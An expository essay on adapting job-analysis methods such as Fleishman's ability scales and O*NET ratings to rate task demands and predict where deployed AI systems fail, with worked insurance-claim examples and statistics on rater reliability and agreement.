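# Using job analysis to rate the demands of AI deployment tasks and predict failure

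## What job analysis is and what it would have to predict

Job analysis is the systematic description of what a job consists of and what it requires of whoever does it. Industrial psychologists, and personnel staff they have trained, do it by watching people work, interviewing workers and their supervisors, reading work records and sending out questionnaires. Employers use the results to choose among applicants, plan training, appraise performance and set pay. Engineers also use them to design equipment for the people who will operate it.

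A job analysis describes the work, including its tasks, tools and working conditions, and what the worker needs to do it. Psychologists usually sort these needs into knowledge (facts learned through study or experience), skills (proficiency gained through practice) and abilities (lasting capacities, such as deductive reasoning, that affect performance on many different tasks). An observer can check the description of the work by watching it, but required abilities aren't visible, so the analyst has to infer them from the work. Some psychologists would exclude that inference from job analysis altogether. Juan Sanchez and Edward Levine, in their chapter of Anderson, Ones and colleagues' *Handbook of Industrial, Work and Organizational Psychology* (2001), regard translating activities into human attributes as the psychological core of the method, and as the step where people without psychological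 training often fail. Anyone who rates tasks for an AI system has to make the same inference and faces the same difficulties.

### A short history

Morris Viteles, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the auditing division of a street railway company, where the payroll listed everyone as an auditing clerk. In *Job Specifications and Diagnostic Tests of Job Competency* (1922), he reported that these clerks held nineteen different jobs, which he grouped by their requirements under eight specifications. He listed 25 abilities, including memory, accuracy and "planfulness", and rated the importance of each ability to each job from 1 (negligible) to 5 (of utmost importance).

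He complained that earlier job descriptions used terms too vague to separate one job from another. In *Vocational Guidance and Job Analysis* (1924), he quoted a published account of the librarian's qualifications, which included accuracy, quickness, neatness and application to routine work, and remarked that it would also fit someone who scraped celery in a soup factory.

Public employment offices took the method to a national scale. The US Employment Service, which Congress created in 1933, at first matched job seekers to vacancies by job title. *Work, Jobs, and Occupations* (Miller, Treiman and colleagues, 1980) recounts how the lack of standard descriptions soon made this difficult. The Department of Labor responded with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose first edition, in 1939, defined about 17,500 jobs. By the last edition, in 1991, trained analysts were visiting workplaces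 and rating each title on nine aptitudes, along with physical demands, interests and training time. The evidence behind the entries was often thin. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), a committee that examined the 1977 edition found that nearly two-thirds of the descriptions were based on observation of fewer than two jobs.

The psychologist Edwin Fleishman and his colleagues developed a general list of human abilities and scales for rating how much of each a job requires. The Department of Labor adopted a version of that list, with 52 abilities, for O*NET, the electronic database that replaced the *Dictionary* in 1998. According to the National Research Council, O*NET's raters give each ability two ratings, one for its importance to the occupation and one for the level the occupation requires. An ability can be important even when the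 required level is low. For example, reading may matter a great deal in a job where all the texts are simple.

### Why people who deploy AI want something similar

An organisation that deploys an AI system has to decide which tasks to give it, which to leave with people and which to share between them. The usual evidence is a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test questions that the system answered correctly. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of that evidence with the high jump. Suppose an athlete has cleared 85% of attempts. That figure is of little use for predicting the next jump because it depends on how high the bar was, and a weak jumper could score higher than a strong one by attempting lower bars. A coach who knows that the athlete can clear two metres,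 however, can predict failure at three metres without having seen an attempt at that height.

The comparison is deliberately simple, as Prunty and colleagues acknowledge. A jump depends on one measured height, while most work draws on several abilities at once, and there is no direct way to measure how much reasoning an insurance claim requires. The analogy still shows the aim, which is to put the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the performer on the same scale.

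Hiring procedures for people concentrate on what distinguishes one candidate from another and assume that all candidates can perceive, reason and communicate at an ordinary adult level. That assumption is unsafe for AI. Prunty and colleagues point out that language models hold far more factual knowledge than any individual, while systems that look highly capable can still be fragile at perceiving and acting in visually complex surroundings. A manager who judges an AI system as if it were a person may therefore trust it with a task because it did well on something people find harder. A list of requirements written for human recruits may also omit the ability whose absence causes an AI system to fail.

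Better prediction would be useful even if the system itself did not improve. A company that knows which cases are likely to go wrong can send them to a person. If failures seem random, the company must either check everything, which uses up much of the time the system saves, or accept errors it cannot locate. Prunty and colleagues therefore argue that a weaker system with systematic failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with erratic failures.

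They also see an advantage in asking experts about the work rather than the technology. A claims handler may not know what next year's model will do, but knows what handling a claim involves, and the work changes more slowly than the models.

Researchers already use job-analysis data to study AI, but mostly to estimate its effect on work rather than to predict when it will fail. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET. Many of these studies produce exposure measures, which are estimates of how far AI could perform or speed up the work of an occupation. Putka and colleagues saw very little contact between this research and the older literature on how to analyse jobs. Exposure measures can help governments think about labour markets, but they were not designed to predict individual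 failures, such as which invoice a system will misread.

### Four steps from a rating to a prediction

To predict AI failure from ability ratings, one has to go through four steps:

1. Raters judge how much of each ability a task requires. The result is the task's demand profile.
2. Testers measure the AI system on the same abilities. The result is its ability profile.
3. A rule compares the two profiles and yields a prediction.
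4. Someone checks the prediction against what the system actually did.

Viteles's work for the railway company contains an early form of the whole sequence. After rating the jobs, he looked for tests that seemed to require the same abilities and gave them to everyone in the division. He then correlated the scores with supervisors' rankings of the clerks' proficiency, comparing only clerks who did the same job. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 a perfect one.) For the largest group of jobs, "Auditing Clerk A", mental arithmetic correlated 0.60 with proficiency, number checking 0.52 and a longer arithmetic test 0.40. He weighted the three tests roughly in proportion to these correlations and set a minimum total of 75 points.

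A minimum total is a compensatory rule, which means strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The pass marks on the separate tests were 14 for arithmetic, 8 for number checking and 30 for mental arithmetic. An applicant with only 10 in arithmetic could still reach 75 points by scoring 8 in number checking and 36 in mental arithmetic. Viteles had compiled no total for typists, and an applicant had to reach the standard on every test. That is close to a weakest-link rule, under which success depends on the ability that falls furthest short of its demand. The applicant with 10 in arithmetic would fail under such a rule. The two rules can therefore lead to opposite predictions from the same scores, and anyone who matches AI systems to tasks has to choose between them.

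The total score for Auditing Clerk A correlated 0.68 with proficiency. That figure is probably too high, because Viteles had used the same clerks to choose the tests and set the weights, and a formula fitted to one group usually fits the next less well. To check it, he planned for the company to follow up everyone it hired with the tests. For three to six months, the company would also send the division head some applicants who had scored below the minimum. Without those extra hires, it could not have learned how many of the people it turned away would have done the job well. Similarly, a firm that gives its AI system only the tasks it is predicted to do well can't learn how many of the other tasks the system would have done well.

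A failed prediction does not by itself show which step was at fault. The raters may have misjudged the task. The test may have measured something other than the ability it is named for, or the list of abilities may have lacked the one that mattered. The measurements may also all have been sound and the prediction rule wrong. Each step therefore needs its own evidence.

### Jobs, activities, tasks and instances

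The steps also have to apply to the same unit of work, but people use words such as "job" and "task" loosely. The table separates four levels, with examples from the railway audit office and Putka and colleagues' O*NET counts.

| Level | Meaning | Example from the audit office | Entries in O*NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | The duties of one kind of worker | Interurban railway receipt auditor | More than 900 occupations, each of which can cover several similar jobs |
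| Activity | A type of work that recurs across jobs | Checking records | 41 general, 332 intermediate and about 2,000 detailed activities |
| Task | A specific piece of work within a job | Checking conductors' cash and tickets against their receipt stubs | About 20,000 |
| Task instance | One occasion on which someone does the task | One conductor's return for one day | None |

An AI system succeeds or fails on individual instances of a task, while most existing ratings describe something broader. In the audit office, for example, money counters needed little or no arithmetic to count money, but they also had to fill in on receipt auditing, so Viteles gave them the auditors' specification, including its arithmetic requirement. That rating was right for hiring because it covered the hardest work that might come up, but it would have predicted far too many failures at counting money on an ordinary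 day.

Occupations are broader still. The National Research Council notes that O*NET's unit "commercial aircraft pilot" could cover a great many jobs, which differ by aircraft, employer and kind of business. Job titles can also stay in use after the work they describe has changed. Miller and colleagues cite a 1927 British dictionary of occupations whose compilers found one term used both for craftsmen who carried out a whole series of operations by hand and for factory workers who tended a machine.

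AI researchers also have trouble deriving ratings of specific tasks from ratings of broader activities. Putka and colleagues describe a study in which Eloundou and colleagues had human annotators label O*NET's detailed activities, then calculated task scores from those labels. Where the scores were ambiguous, the researchers had to collect labels for the tasks directly. Prunty and colleagues had a related problem. They could rate benchmark questions individually, but most workplaces have no collection of recorded task instances to rate, so they asked employees about broad activities and about the importance of each ability rather than its level.

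### What counts as a useful prediction

If a system succeeds on 85 of every 100 tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 85% of the time but will miss every failure. The percentage of correct predictions is therefore a poor measure, and ability ratings have to improve on simple baselines like this one. One common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing and always predicting success both score 0.5, while a perfect predictor scores 1. A manager deciding how much human checking to pay for also needs the predicted probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match actual success rates. For example, about 70% of the tasks with a predicted 70% chance of success should succeed.

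A tougher baseline ignores abilities and uses only the system's past success rate on the same kind of task. Viteles faced a similar challenge about human workers from Henry Link, who wrote *Employment Psychology*. Link held that a psychologist should try out tests on many workers of known quality and keep the tests that best identified the good ones, without needing to name the abilities involved. Viteles replied that other psychologists needed a record of the analysis and that managers needed to know what competence in a job consisted of. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows that naming the abilities makes the predictions more accurate.

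Link's method depends on having many workers already in the job, just as a success rate depends on many past attempts. A task that nobody has yet given to the system has no such history, so ratings could be worth the effort there. A fair test must therefore use tasks that played no part in building the predictor. Testing on new kinds of task is harder than testing on new instances of a familiar task, and closer to predicting how the system will do on something it has never tried.

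The predictions must also hold for single tasks. An analyst could correctly forecast that a system will do better at bookkeeping than at warehouse scheduling and still not know which ledger entries to check. Prunty and colleagues do not claim that their workplace score can make predictions for single tasks. They describe it as comparative, not as a calibrated probability of success, and recommend using it to decide what to pilot.

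## How a task is rated for the abilities it requires

Raters can produce comparable demand profiles only if they use the same list of abilities and define each one the same way. People who know a job well rarely have such a list. *Fleishman's Taxonomy of Human Abilities* (2010), a white paper from the hiring-test developer I/O Solutions, gives the example of an expert who might say that breaking down a door requires "door-breaking ability". That label only renames the task, so it doesn't help an employer choose a test or connect the task to any other.

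Fleishman's method instead gives raters a fixed list of abilities, with a separate scale for each. These ability requirement scales later developed into the Fleishman Job Analysis Survey, and *The Fleishman Job Analysis survey* (2012) describes its use in a wide range of jobs.

### Fleishman's scales, step by step

For an early trial of the scales, Theologus and Fleishman (1971), in *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, asked nine university students to rate 38 tasks on 37 abilities. The tasks were laboratory tests of movement and reaction, such as putting pins into a pegboard as fast as possible. Each student had a manual with two facing pages for each ability, and followed these steps:

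1. Read the description of the task and picture everything the person has to do.
2. On the left-hand page, read the definition of the ability and a chart that distinguishes it from similar abilities.
3. Decide whether the task requires the ability at all. If it doesn't, mark "does not apply", which counts as zero, and go on to the next ability.
4. If it does, turn to the right-hand page and rate the amount on a seven-point scale, using the example tasks printed beside it.

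The chart is meant to help raters distinguish abilities that differ in only one or two respects, such as mathematical reasoning and number facility. I/O Solutions defines mathematical reasoning as understanding a problem and choosing a method to solve it, and number facility as doing the arithmetic quickly and correctly. An AI system that picks the right formula but multiplies wrongly has fallen short in number facility, and a rater who confuses the two abilities will look for the failure in the wrong place.

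Theologus and Fleishman also told the students to pay more attention to an ability's definition than to its name, since they might have seen the name used elsewhere with another meaning. The same advice applies to people who rate tasks for AI. A software engineer, for instance, may take "memory" to mean hardware, or the notes that a system keeps between sessions.

The example tasks beside the scale are called anchors. The rater judges whether the task being rated requires more or less of the ability than each anchor does, which is easier than choosing a number without examples. The table gives O*NET's anchors for three abilities, slightly shortened, on its scale from 0 to 7.

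| Ability | Low anchor | Middle anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 2: understand highway signs | 4: understand an apartment lease | 6: understand a manual on repairing AI systems |
| Deductive reasoning | 2: know that a stalled car can coast downhill | 5: decide what to consider in selecting stocks | 6: design an aircraft wing from aerodynamic principles |
| Problem sensitivity | 2: recognise that an unplugged lamp won't work | 4: notice from a client's mood that something is bothering them | 6: recognise a disease early, from a few symptoms |

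Each ability has its own anchors, so the same number can stand for quite different amounts of difficulty on different scales. A task rated 5 for deductive reasoning and 4 for written comprehension doesn't necessarily demand more reasoning than reading. Comparing a task's demand with a performer's level on the same ability is safe. But the weakest-link rule also requires comparing shortfalls across abilities to find the largest, and a one-point shortfall may not mean the same thing on two scales.

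Anchors also go out of date. In O*NET's *Level Scale Anchors*, which reproduces an earlier set, the repair manual at level 6 was about missile guidance systems. O*NET has since rewritten the anchors that were obsolete or hard to understand. The new manual is still at level 6, although it may be easier or harder to read than the old one. An organisation that wants to compare its ratings from year to year should therefore record which anchors its raters used.

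The anchors also reflect what people find hard, which is a larger problem when rating tasks for AI. The highest anchor for memorisation, at level 6, is to recite a 300-word speech after studying it for 15 minutes. Any computer can store the speech and reproduce it exactly. A high demand level is therefore not in itself a reason to expect an AI system to fail.

### What the number means

Theologus and Fleishman asked for the lowest amount of the ability with which someone could do the task without error. People who do the work may have far more than this minimum. A US Air Force project that adapted Fleishman's method, described in *Methodology for Identifying Abilities for Job Specialties (MIDAS)* (Dittmar, Weissmuller and colleagues, 1994), instead asked personnel how much of each ability a fully qualified person in their specialty had, and how much an average high school or college graduate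 had. Comparing the two amounts can help show what training has to add. But if qualified officers are excellent writers, they will get a high rating for written expression even where the job requires only short notes. The minimum is more useful for predicting failure.

The students also had to assume that the person had already learned the task, so their ratings leave out the difficulty of learning it. This could matter for an AI system that has never seen a company's forms or learned its unwritten rules.

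Some of the scales combine more than one aspect of a task. Under the instructions, a task can get a medium rating by being medium on two aspects, or high on one and low on the other. For example, a long report in plain English and a single paragraph of dense legal prose might both get a 4 for written comprehension. An AI system could handle one and fail on the other, and the rating would not predict this.

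The students erred mainly in deciding whether a task required an ability. They tended to give fairly high ratings to abilities that seemed to play little part in performance. Theologus and Fleishman could check this because 400 people had earlier done all 38 tasks, and the pattern of their scores showed which tasks drew on the same abilities. The students' ratings put two tests of posture in a tie for second place on control precision, the ability to move controls to exact positions, but people's scores on the tasks linked these tests only weakly to the matching ability. The comparison may explain part of the mismatch, since the earlier analysis had named that ability "psychomotor coordination". Still, the same error appeared on several scales. It is easy to think of a way an ability might help with a task. Theologus and Fleishman suggested more training or revised instructions as a remedy.

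### How O*NET rates occupations

O*NET uses a similar method on a much larger scale, but for whole occupations rather than single tasks. Its 52 abilities fall into four groups:

- 21 cognitive abilities, such as written comprehension and deductive reasoning
- 10 psychomotor abilities, such as finger dexterity and reaction time
- 9 physical abilities, such as stamina and trunk strength
- 12 sensory abilities, such as night vision and speech recognition.

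Eight trained occupational analysts rate each occupation. Each analyst gives every ability an importance rating from 1 to 5 and a level rating from 0 to 7, for a total of 832 ratings per occupation, and O\*NET publishes the averages. The analysts use the anchors and written information about the occupation, including its tasks, work activities and working conditions. Fleisher and Tsacoumis (2012), in *O\*NET Analyst Occupational Abilities Ratings*, added the previous panel's ratings to these materials for occupations that had been rated before.

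This saves effort and keeps the database stable, but it means the new ratings are not independent judgements. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, think it may partly explain why O*NET's analysts agree so closely. An organisation that wants to test whether its raters agree should not show them anyone else's ratings first.

If at least six of the eight analysts give an ability the lowest importance rating, O*NET marks its level as "not relevant" for that occupation. Peripheral vision, for instance, is not relevant for tax preparers or historians. One analyst's rating can decide whether an ability gets a level. For sales managers, one can work out from the averages and spread that O*NET reports that six analysts gave the lowest importance rating to multilimb coordination and five gave it to manual dexterity. The level for multilimb coordination is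 therefore "not relevant", while manual dexterity keeps an average level of 0.38.

Burgoyne and Reeder report ratings for 78 occupations, or 4,056 combinations of an occupation and an ability. The rule applied to 679 of these (about 17%), and nearly all of them involved physical, psychomotor or sensory abilities. Dynamic flexibility, which means bending and stretching quickly and repeatedly, was not relevant to 70 of the 78 occupations. Among the 21 cognitive abilities, the rule applied only to spatial orientation. For an AI system that works with documents, the rule would therefore remove abilities that nobody was likely to ask about and leave almost all the others, so the levels have to show how one office task differs from another.

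### Why analysts rate the abilities

O*NET asks incumbents, the people who hold the jobs, about their tasks and work activities, which they know best. Analysts rate the abilities because they are likely to understand the definitions better. Burgoyne and Reeder add that some incumbents may inflate their ratings to influence decisions about pay or training.

The Air Force project gives a more favourable picture of incumbents. Dittmar and colleagues started with 53 abilities, cut them to 28 and simplified the definitions as far as they could. When they tried the survey on four bomb-disposal specialists, all four seemed to have little trouble with the abilities. They had difficulty with the importance scale, which ran backwards, from 0 for the highest importance to 10 for the lowest. The researchers later sent a revised version to personnel in eight specialties, and their ratings were highly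 consistent.

For AI deployment, it seems sensible to divide the work much as O*NET does. Claims handlers can describe what happens when a claim arrives, including unusual cases that aren't in the manual. People who have practised with the definitions can then turn that description into ratings. Either group may be biased, since an employee who fears replacement has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty of the work, and a supplier who wants to sell the system has a reason to understate it.

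### Importance and level

The anchors show the difference between importance and level. A delivery driver who can't read road signs will get lost or cause an accident, so written comprehension is essential to the job. But reading highway signs is O*NET's anchor for level 2, which almost every adult applicant can meet.

O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the same distinction with the skill of speaking, which is important to both lawyers and paralegals. To make the two kinds of rating easier to read, O*NET converts both to a scale from 0 to 100:

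standardised score = (rating − lowest possible rating) ÷ (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating) × 100

An importance rating of 3 becomes 50 because it is halfway between 1 and 5, and a level rating of 5 becomes 71. On the converted level scale, lawyers need speaking at 70 and paralegals at 54. The scale's anchors include interviewing job applicants at 57 and arguing a case before the Supreme Court at 85.

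One ability can be more important than another but required at a lower level. In O*NET's ratings for sales managers, information ordering (arranging things by a given rule) is slightly more important than mathematical reasoning, at 3.13 against 2.88, but the job requires it at a lower level, 3.00 against 3.75. The gap in importance is small and comes from only two individual ratings, so it is weak evidence. For most abilities in this occupation, importance and level rise and fall together, which may be one reason people confuse them.

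Predicting failure requires the level rating. If an AI system can read road signs reliably, making the signs more important won't cause it to misread them. The importance rating helps judge how much harm a shortfall in ability would do.

Studies of whole occupations often combine an ability's importance and level into one number. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, weighted each ability by (importance / 5) × (level / 7). An ability with an importance of 5 and a level of 2 then gets the same weight, 0.29, as one with an importance of 2 and a level of 5. That may be acceptable in a broad index of how closely occupations match what robots do, but a system at level 3 would meet the demand in the first case and fall short in the second.

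### Two methods that rate the work instead

Both Fleishman's scales and O*NET ask raters to judge abilities directly. Ernest McCormick and his colleagues at Purdue University avoided much of that judgement with the Position Analysis Questionnaire. Its raters go through 187 standard work elements, such as using written materials as a source of information, and rate how large a part each plays in the job. McCormick's group collected these ratings for many jobs, along with the test scores of people who held them, and fitted formulas that predicted each job's average scores from its ratings. An analyst can then estimate the abilities a new job requires by putting its ratings into the same formulas.

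This method spares raters the hardest inference, but it relies on people ending up in jobs that suit them, so that the typical scores of people in a job indicate what the job requires. Companies use the same few AI models for very different jobs, so a model's use in a job is not evidence that it can do the work. A version for AI would have to fit its formulas to records of success and failure instead.

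Sidney Fine's functional job analysis describes what a worker does with data, people and things, using a ranked list of functions for each. In the version that the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* used, work with data rises from comparing and copying, through computing, compiling and analysing, to coordinating and synthesising. The rater chooses the function that best describes the job's highest demand. Deciding whether a policy covers an insurance claim would count as analysing data. The rating is quick, and people who do the work can easily check it, but "analysing" covers both a claim that anyone could settle in a minute and one that requires resolving a contradiction between two documents.

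### Rating an insurance claim

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent to read a customer's claim and policy, decide whether the policy covers the claim, and draft a reply. Three raters score the task's demand for each ability from 0 (not required) to 5 (the highest level), using anchors the company wrote for its own work.

| Ability | What it involves here | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
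|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | Understanding the claim and the policy | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Deductive reasoning | Applying the policy's rules to the facts of the claim | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Problem sensitivity | Noticing that something is wrong | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.67 |

A full profile would have more rows. Drafting the reply requires written expression, for example.

The three raters nearly agree about deductive reasoning, but their ratings of problem sensitivity differ by as much as three points on a five-point scale. Both abilities have the same mean rating and a median of 4, so a manager who saw only those figures would conclude that the task demands the two equally and would miss the disagreement. Asking the raters about importance might not reveal it either, since all three could believe that noticing problems is essential.

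The raters may have had different claims in mind. Rater A perhaps pictured a routine claim with all the papers in order, and Rater C one in which the repair invoice is dated before the accident. If such claims sometimes arrive, Rater C has followed Fleishman's instruction more closely, because an agent that misses them isn't working without error. But a 5 for the whole task would exaggerate the difficulty of most claims and lead the company to expect too many failures on routine ones, the same problem as with Viteles's money counters.

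The company should therefore ask the raters for their reasons before it combines their numbers. If they had different claims in mind, it can rate routine and suspicious claims as separate tasks, or rate each claim as it comes in. Averaging the 2 and the 5 would give 3.5, which fits neither kind of claim.

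## How far human raters agree

The three insurance raters differed by up to three points on problem sensitivity. Before a company relies on such ratings, it needs to know how much disagreement is normal and how much would spoil a prediction. *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975) distinguishes two kinds of statistic for this. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently raters put things in the same order and at the same relative distances, while inter-rater agreement is how close their absolute ratings are.

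Predicting failure requires agreement between raters as well as reliability. Suppose two people rate four tasks for deductive reasoning. One rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings are perfectly reliable, even though they never give a task the same score. A company could use either set to find which task is easiest to automate. But for an AI system at level 3, the two sets lead to opposite predictions about the third task, because one rater puts it within the system's reach and the other puts it just beyond.

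### The formulas

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures reliability. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. O*NET uses a version that ignores differences in how strict the raters are overall. For a single rater, it is

ICC(1) = V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance between the things rated and E is the error variance, which is large when one rater thinks task A harder than task B and another thinks the reverse. Averaging the ratings of k people divides the error variance by k:

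ICC(k) = V ÷ (V + E/k)

The Spearman-Brown formula goes from one of these figures to the other without V and E. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For example, if one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of eight has 0.89. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable, so it won't hold if the extra raters know less about the work.

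A common measure of agreement is r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

r_WG = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random ratings)

The agreement index is 1 if all the raters give the same number and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random ratings would. If every level is equally likely, random ratings on a scale with A levels have a variance of (A² − 1) ÷ 12. The insurance company's scale runs from 0 to 5, so it has six levels and a random variance of 2.92.

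| Ability | Ratings | Observed variance | r_WG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 3, 3, 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Deductive reasoning | 3, 4, 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Problem sensitivity | 2, 4, 5 | 2.33 | 0.20 |

The results depend on how we assume random ratings would be distributed. If nobody would ever rate an office task 0 or 1 on these abilities, only four levels are in use. The random variance is then 1.25, and r_WG for written comprehension falls from 0.89 to 0.73 although no rating has changed. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* warns that conclusions about agreement depend strongly on the choice of statistic. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) showed the same problem for reliability in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, where different coefficients gave different values on the same data. A figure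 such as "0.85 agreement" therefore means little unless the company also records the formula and the number of raters.

### What earlier job analyses achieved

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. It separated ratings of specific tasks from ratings of general activities, such as supervising other people's work. The table gives the average reliabilities between raters, first as the studies reported them and then after Dierdorff and Wilson used the Spearman-Brown formula to adjust them to the same number of raters and a questionnaire of 100 items.

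| What people rated, and who rated it | Estimates | As reported | With 5 raters | With 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, all sources | 119 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Tasks, incumbents | 100 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Tasks, analysts | 10 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Tasks, supervisors and other experts | 9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| General activities, all sources | 95 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| General activities, incumbents | 7 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
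| General activities, analysts | 86 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

With equal numbers of raters, incumbents are the least reliable raters of tasks. Five analysts reach a reliability of 0.76, while 25 incumbents reach 0.61. Incumbents look most reliable in the reported figures because their samples averaged about 244 people, against 16 for analysts, and averaging over more raters hides much of the disagreement between individuals. The analysts' advantage is based on only ten estimates, though, and for general activities it is small with five raters and disappears with 25.

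Dierdorff and Wilson also estimated that the true reliability of task ratings mostly lies between 0.45 and 1.00, so a company can't assume that its own raters will come near the average of 0.77.

Reliability also varied with what the raters judged about a task. The reported values were 0.77 for importance, 0.70 for frequency, 0.67 for time spent and 0.63 for difficulty. Difficulty is the closest of these to demand level, so its low reported ranking is discouraging, but it ranked second after the correction to five raters, at 0.37 against 0.43 for importance.

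People are not fully consistent with themselves either. When raters repeated a whole questionnaire an average of six and a half weeks later, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69. Few jobs change much in that time, so most of the difference probably came from the raters. When raters judged the difficulty of tasks, their average consistency with themselves was only 0.49.

All these figures are for work that an observer could in principle watch. Dierdorff and Wilson left out ratings of knowledge, skills and abilities, which are the kind used in a demand profile and which they expected to be less reliable.

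### O*NET's 0.98

O*NET's analysts are much more reliable than those averages suggest. In Cycle 26, which Burgoyne and Reeder reported in December 2025, panels of eight analysts rated 78 occupations, and the median reliability within an occupation was 0.98 for both importance and level. Only one occupation, fishing and hunting workers, missed the target of 0.80.

Absolute agreement was also high. The median standard deviation of the eight ratings was 0.35, equivalent to seven analysts giving the same rating and the eighth differing by one point.

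A company shouldn't expect 0.98 from its own raters, because that figure is the reliability of an average of eight people. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single analyst would have a reliability of about 0.86. The 0.80 target is also easier to meet than it sounds, since a panel of eight reaches it if each member has a reliability of only 0.33. Three raters with that same individual reliability would reach 0.60.

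The 0.98 is also high partly because O*NET's list is so varied. Within an occupation, the figure measures how consistently analysts order all 52 abilities, from deductive reasoning to trunk strength. A tax preparer obviously needs reasoning more than trunk strength, and that contrast raises V in the formula even if the analysts differ about the finer distinctions between mental abilities.

The insurance ratings show how strong this effect can be. The mean ratings for the three abilities in the table lie between 3.33 and 3.67, leaving almost no difference between abilities for the raters to agree on. The single-rater ICC is −0.33, which indicates no reliability. If all three raters also scored the task 0 for stamina, the ICC would rise to 0.87, even though they would still disagree just as much about problem sensitivity.

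Finally, seeing earlier ratings probably helps the analysts agree. In Cycle 26, they disagreed too widely about the level of an ability in 0.27% of cases, compared with less than 0.1% in most of the previous nine cycles. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that this may be because the analysts had no earlier ratings for 20 of the 78 occupations. Even 0.27% is very low, but the test for excessive disagreement is lenient. With eight raters, it catches only ratings with a standard deviation above about 1.4 points.

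The test is still worth copying. O*NET withholds an average if its standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters) is above 0.51. By that rule, the insurance company could use its averages for written comprehension and deductive reasoning, which both have standard errors of 0.33. It would have to withhold its average for problem sensitivity, which has a standard error of 0.88.

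### Telling one occupation from another

Predicting where an AI system will fail requires knowing which tasks demand more of an ability than others. Reliability calculated across the abilities within one occupation doesn't show whether raters can judge this, so Burgoyne and Reeder also measured how consistently analysts ordered occupations on each ability. They used 965 sets of ratings from the latest ten cycles, in which some occupations appear more than once. The table shows some of the results.

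| Ability | Importance, one analyst | Level, one analyst | Level, average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static strength | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Written comprehension | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Problem sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Information ordering | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Memorisation | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Time sharing (switching between activities) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
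| Selective attention | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

A single analyst rates level more reliably than importance for all 52 abilities. This helps in predicting failure, which depends on the level. But a single analyst's level ratings are less reliable for the 21 cognitive abilities, with a median reliability of 0.71, than for the ten psychomotor abilities, with a median of 0.84.

A panel of three could expect to reach 0.86 for problem sensitivity but only 0.59 for selective attention, if its members were as good as O*NET's analysts and the tasks they rated were as varied as O*NET's occupations. The second condition is hard to meet because O*NET covers occupations as different as historian and hunter, while a company may want to compare 20 kinds of insurance claim.

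O*NET's ratings of selective attention, the ability to concentrate without being distracted, are unreliable because occupations differ little in how much of it they require. Analysts rate it as precisely as they rate deductive reasoning, with a standard error of 0.15 points for the eight-analyst average in both cases, but occupations vary about twice as much in the deductive reasoning they require. The low reliability therefore doesn't show that analysts misunderstand the definition of selective attention. If a company's tasks all need similar amounts of reasoning, its reasoning ratings could be just as unreliable, even with excellent raters.

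### Where the errors come from

Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, listed 16 ways ratings can go wrong. They took most of the evidence from research on other kinds of judgement and offered the list as likely problems to investigate, without claiming to know how large each one is.

| Group | Sources of error |
|---|---|
| Influence of other people | Conformity, shifts to more extreme views, loss of motivation |
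| Presenting oneself well | Managing impressions, giving socially desirable answers, giving the answers the analyst seems to want |
| Limits on what people can take in | Too much information, rules of thumb, rating a stereotype of the job |
| Biases in judgement | Carelessness, irrelevant information, too little information, the order of the questions, halo effects (letting one impression colour every rating), leniency or severity, effects of the rating method |

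Although some of these make raters disagree, conformity has the opposite effect. If Rater A were a junior employee who changed a 2 to a 4 in a meeting to match the others, r_WG for problem sensitivity would rise from 0.20 to 0.89. Nobody would have learned anything about the claims, and the company would no longer be able to tell from the ratings that its raters had different claims in mind.

Discussion can also push ratings towards the ends of the scale. Morgeson and Campion cite a study by Sackett and Wilson of assessment centres, where several assessors watch job candidates and then discuss their ratings until they agree. When three assessors initially gave a 5, the top of the scale, the group settled on 5 in 81% of cases, but when three initially gave a 3, the middle of the scale, the group settled on 3 in only 61%.

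Raters should therefore write down their ratings before they talk to each other, and the company should calculate reliability and agreement from those first ratings. Discussing the ratings afterwards is still useful for finding out why they differ.

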